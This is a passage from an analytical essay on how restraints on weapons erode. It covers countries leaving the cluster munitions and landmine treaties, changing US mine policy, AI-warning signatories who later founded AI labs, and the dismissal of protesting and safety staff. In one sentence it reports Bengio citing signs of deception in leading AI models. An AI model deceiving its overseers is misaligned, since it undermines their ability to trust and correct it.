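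The critics have a stronger case on institutions. When the British government renamed its institute in 2025, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Britain's best-funded body on AI risks therefore looks mainly at misuse, security and loss of control, and the country still has no general AI law that would cover the excluded subjects. Ministers chose that remit and might have done so without any warnings about extinction, but the warnings had led to an institute whose remit was easy to narrow.

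Some members of the two camps have since moved closer together. The 2025 call for red lines covers mass surveillance, children's safety and mass unemployment as well as the loss of human control. Its signatories include Connected by Data, a British group that helped organise the complaint about Bletchley.

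## How gains are lost

Governments and companies tend to drop a restraint when it becomes hard to keep or when nobody is left to complain. Since 2014, this has happened when a new threat appeared, when the government changed, when companies were competing with each other, and when the people who campaigned for the restraint left.

### Lithuania leaves the cluster munitions treaty

In September 2023 Lithuania joined the other members of the cluster munitions treaty in condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor", as Just Security notes. Ten months later its parliament voted to leave. The government gave notice in September 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025.

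Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, so it gave up almost nothing by joining the convention that bans them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, keeping the promise meant forgoing a weapon it might need. According to Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions*, the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, told parliament that a country preparing its defence would be very wrong to announce what it would not use. He complained that Lithuania could neither buy cluster munitions nor train with them. He also called modern types "much safer", as the British government had believed the M85 to be.

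The treaty's exit rules encourage a worried government to leave early. Lex International (2024) explains that a departing state must give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, then wait six months. If it is at war when the six months run out, it stays a member until the war ends. A government that wants the weapon for a future war therefore has to leave in peacetime.

The other members had urged Lithuania in September 2024 to reconsider. The ICRC said that no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before, and Human Rights Watch counted at least 47 countries that condemned the exit. They could do nothing stronger, since Lithuania had followed the rules. Lithuania planned to acquire cluster munitions but is not among the users listed in Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026).

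### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

On 7 March 2025, the day after Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told his parliament that Poland might leave too, according to Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Poland had never joined that treaty, but it did belong to the landmine treaty, and later that month ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Finland's prime minister followed in April.

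| Country | Gave notice | Left | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | In March 2025 its defence minister said it had none |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A factory for anti-tank mines, which the treaty never covered |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Production |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines for €100 million |
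| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Production of millions, and possibly minefields on its borders |

All five cited the danger from Russia. Arms Control Today adds that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies. The Baltic states and Poland therefore had two reasons to expect to fight with the weapons they already had.

Production lags behind the announcements. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) quotes the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, who said in October that nobody had signed a contract. Finland hopes to sign by the end of 2027, start production by 2028 and receive the full order in the 2030s, and says it will keep the mines in warehouses in peacetime. In July the Polish army was consulting manufacturers, and Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz,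 hoped to make millions of mines, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają*. By September Polish engineers had designed mines that jump up and scatter fragments and others that go off when someone pulls a wire, according to Spider's Web's *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy* (2026). Nasz Dziennik's *Łotwa* (2026) describes Latvia's factory, which should open in 2028. In early December 2026 Global Rift still described NATO's eastern members as planning to lay mines.

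In 2025, at least 22 member states, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General objected to the exits from the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). A Cambodian landmine survivor handed the treaty's president an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. The final report of the members' meeting in Geneva that December expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called this too weak.

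The members were firmer with Ukraine. A country at war cannot leave the treaty, so Ukraine told them in July 2025 that it was suspending it instead. The members' report affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". It is awkward that they rebuked a country under attack for seeking a pause, after only expressing regret when five countries at peace left altogether.

The treaty had 166 members before the exits and has 162 now, so one state must have joined in the meantime. Its members make up about 82 per cent of the world's states, down from 84 per cent.

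### Three presidents' orders on American mines

The United States never joined the landmine treaty. Its restraint rested mostly on presidential policy, which the next president could rewrite without asking Congress.

| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | Stopped buying and making anti-personnel mines, and limited their use to Korea |
| January 2020 | Trump | Allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere |
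| June 2022 | Biden | Restored the limit to Korea and barred most transfers |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Sent mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception" |
| December 2025 | Trump | Cancelled the 2022 policy and the limit to Korea |

In 2020 the White House said that Obama's limits on mines could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage". In 2024 Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Ukraine needed mines to slow down the small groups Russia had begun sending to attack on foot. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo of 2 December 2025, and the public learned of it from The Washington Post more than two weeks later.

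In 2024 Biden's administration broke its own rule because a partner was losing ground, so the elections do not explain that row. This ended what Landmine Monitor (2025) describes as a 32-year moratorium on exports. The administration defended the decision by saying the mines would switch themselves off, but FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, argues in a brief (2022, since updated) that such mechanisms often fail.

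Practice changed less than policy did. By Abramson's account, the United States neither made nor used mines in these years. The 2020 policy lasted less than two and a half years and had little effect on practice. The 2025 policy may have more, because a commander can now act on it without asking Washington. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* (2020, since updated) again lists the United States among the countries that develop, produce or acquire mines.

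A new president can revoke an earlier president's executive order, as Trump did on his first day back in office with Biden's 2023 order on AI. Obama's 2009 order that interrogators keep to the methods in the Army's manual became harder to undo in 2015, when Congress made that rule law. Trump had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding, but he did not do so.

### What the signers of the AI letters did next

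If a company refuses to build a technology, a rival gets the business. Each company can therefore reason that the technology will exist anyway and that it should be the one to build it. Several people who signed warnings about AI have since reasoned this way.

Elon Musk signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, the 2018 pledge not to build them and the 2023 pause letter. Four months after the pause letter he announced his company xAI, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, on the same scale as Anthropic's. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that xAI and SpaceX, which had bought it, were competing in a Pentagon contest for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms.

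Musk did not strictly break his word by founding xAI, because the pause letter asked all laboratories to stop together, and someone can support that without being willing to stop alone. The 2018 pledge, however, bound its signers whatever others did. Musk could argue that a swarm taking orders from a person is not autonomous, but that depends on how much the drones decide for themselves after receiving the order, a question diplomats in Geneva have failed to settle.

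Demis Hassabis also signed in 2015 and 2018. TIME reported in 2024 that when Google bought his company, DeepMind, in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. In 2025 Google dropped its own promise on weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the explanation, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. His reasoning resembles Musk's, but the rival he fears is a country.

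Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. He left the company the next year and in June 2024 founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised a billion dollars within three months. He and his co-founders said that a company with a single goal and no products to sell could protect its safety work from commercial pressure. The statement had asked for no particular restraint, so he broke no promise by founding the company, but he added another laboratory trying to build what the signers had called a possible cause of extinction.

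Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, instead founded a nonprofit called LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. He said he was responding to signs of deception in the leading models. But he began with about $30 million, far less than Sutskever's $1 billion.

Officials cannot tell signers who always planned to start a competitor from sincere signers who lost hope that everyone would stop together, because both groups act the same way afterwards.

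### When the organisers leave

Employees won Google's 2018 promise on weapons, and such a promise depends on people who remember it and are willing to protest. Suppose that 15 per cent of Google's staff leave every year (an invented rate). About 800 of the 3,000 people who signed the letter on Project Maven would still be there eight years later. Google has roughly doubled in size since the letter, so the signers' share of the workforce would have fallen from 3.5 per cent to about half of one per cent, even if none of them had changed their mind.

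The most active people often leave first. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the protests at Google in 2018, resigned the next year after saying managers had told her to give up her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating against her. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, took her expertise to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control as a campaigner, but Google's managers no longer had to face her at work.

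By 2024 Google was also more willing to dismiss employees. On 16 April that year employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that Google shared with Amazon. The police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said they had disrupted offices and kept colleagues from working, and that it had confirmed each person's involvement. The organisers said some of those dismissed had taken no part in the sit-ins. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

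The Maven staff wrote a letter and the Nimbus staff occupied an executive's office, so Google can fairly say the two protests were different. But a letter no longer achieved much either. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed one asking the company to end its military contracts, and TIME reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated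 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. California's whistleblower law probably would not help that researcher, because it protects reports to the authorities or within the company, and METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Colleagues will draw conclusions from the dismissals whatever the reason for them. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

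Disarmament groups are losing people and money as well. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners and reports that the funds available to humanitarian groups fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Campaigners said they could no longer afford to do some of their research or bring survivors to conferences, and that American visas had become harder to get.

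### How scholars explain the erosion of norms

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle describes how norms grow, but norms can also weaken. Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) traces this in the American treatment of prisoners after September 2001. Officials he called norm revisionists first argued in secret that the ban on torture did not cover certain methods, then defended those methods in public when the press exposed them. Respectable people began to take sides on a question that had been settled, and other governments could now cite the American example.

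Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn (2012), in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes*, pay more attention to how other states respond to a violation. If a state breaks a norm and nobody punishes it, others conclude that they can break it with little consequence and do the same. The violations can spread much as adoption once did, until the norm disappears or another replaces it. The exits of 2025 partly fit this account. Lithuania faced only criticism for leaving the cluster munitions treaty, and within two weeks of its exit four governments announced that they wanted to leave the landmine treaty. But all four were reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and might have left without Lithuania's example.

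Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann (2020) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that a norm weakens when critics dispute whether it is right at all. Disputes over whether or how it applies to a particular case can even strengthen it, because everyone taking part assumes that the norm is valid and ends up with a clearer idea of what it requires.

Their distinction separates cases that look alike. Ukraine asked to be excused for the length of a war, which is a dispute about how the treaty applies, even if the treaty doesn't allow such an exception. Finland promised to keep its mines in warehouses until an emergency, which suggests that it still sees them as an exceptional weapon. Kasčiūnas went further by arguing that a country should never announce in advance what it won't use. That would make every ban on a weapon a mistake, including the ban on chemical weapons. But he also said that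 modern cluster munitions were safer, as though he accepted that harm to civilians was a fair objection. Hegseth's memo is closer to outright rejection, since it lets commanders choose the place and time.

A government that rejects a norm has good reason to say that its case is an exception, so an observer can mistake the start of a rejection for a dispute about how the norm applies.

### A failed norm, or one for peacetime?

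Eight members of the landmine treaty shared a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five have since left, and Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations. The other two, Norway and Russia's ally Belarus, have done neither. No member without a land border with Russia has left.

Critics of the treaty can raise the serious objection that it failed where it mattered. Most of its members face no imminent invasion, so their promise not to use mines means little. If a ban holds only while generals have no use for the weapon, it does not restrain them.

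Like Finland, Norway borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Norway is the best evidence that bordering Russia doesn't force a state to leave. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in 2025 that he regretted Finland's decision to leave the mine treaty, because weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines. But Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's about 1,340, so Norway gives up less by staying.

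The treaty's current president, Ambassador Eunice Tembo Luambia of Zambia, noted in *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines* that members facing armed groups that lay home-made mines had remained "steady against these weapons". That is true of several countries with long internal wars, but their governments had less to gain by leaving the treaty, because mines are more useful against an invading army than against guerrillas.

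Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why Norms Rarely Die* that observers often mistake the violation of a norm, or a change in it, for its death. The landmine ban supports their argument so far. It no longer binds most of Russia's neighbours, but it still binds more than four-fifths of the world's states. The ban is best described as a norm that most states follow unless they are in acute danger of invasion, though Norway still follows it despite bordering Russia. This description will need revising if a country far from Russia leaves, since that country could not give the same reason.

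### What has kept restraint in place

Destroying a weapon has lasted better than promising not to use it. Finland destroyed more than a million mines to comply with the mine ban treaty. Having reversed its decision, it must now pay about €100 for each replacement and wait until the 2030s for the last of them. The United States kept some three million mines throughout its changes of policy, and could send some to Ukraine as soon as Biden allowed it. Ukraine had never finished destroying its own. A software company that gives up a use for its model still has the model, and can restore that use by editing its rules.

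Verification helps because it lets each government check whether the others are cheating. International inspectors watched the destruction of every chemical weapon that members of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it in secret for about two decades. Even with inspections, Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the chemical treaty in 2013, although inspectors later identified its air force as responsible for several attacks.

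The landmine treaty relies on reports from its members and from the campaigners who publish Landmine Monitor. The campaigners' evidence of Ukrainian mine use included devices that drones had apparently dropped (UN News, 2025). Such work requires researchers and travel, so the loss of funding endangers the treaty's main check on compliance as well as the campaign.

Professional codes can survive a change of government if the profession can punish its members. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions, and states that carry them out have had trouble finding doctors willing to help. The American Psychological Association did worse. An independent review found in 2015 that its officials had worked with the Defense Department to keep its ethics rules loose enough for members to go on assisting with interrogations. The association then barred members from national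 security interrogations. AI engineers need no licence, so a code could not be enforced by revoking one, but it could still give a junior engineer something stronger than her own conscience to cite when she refuses an assignment.
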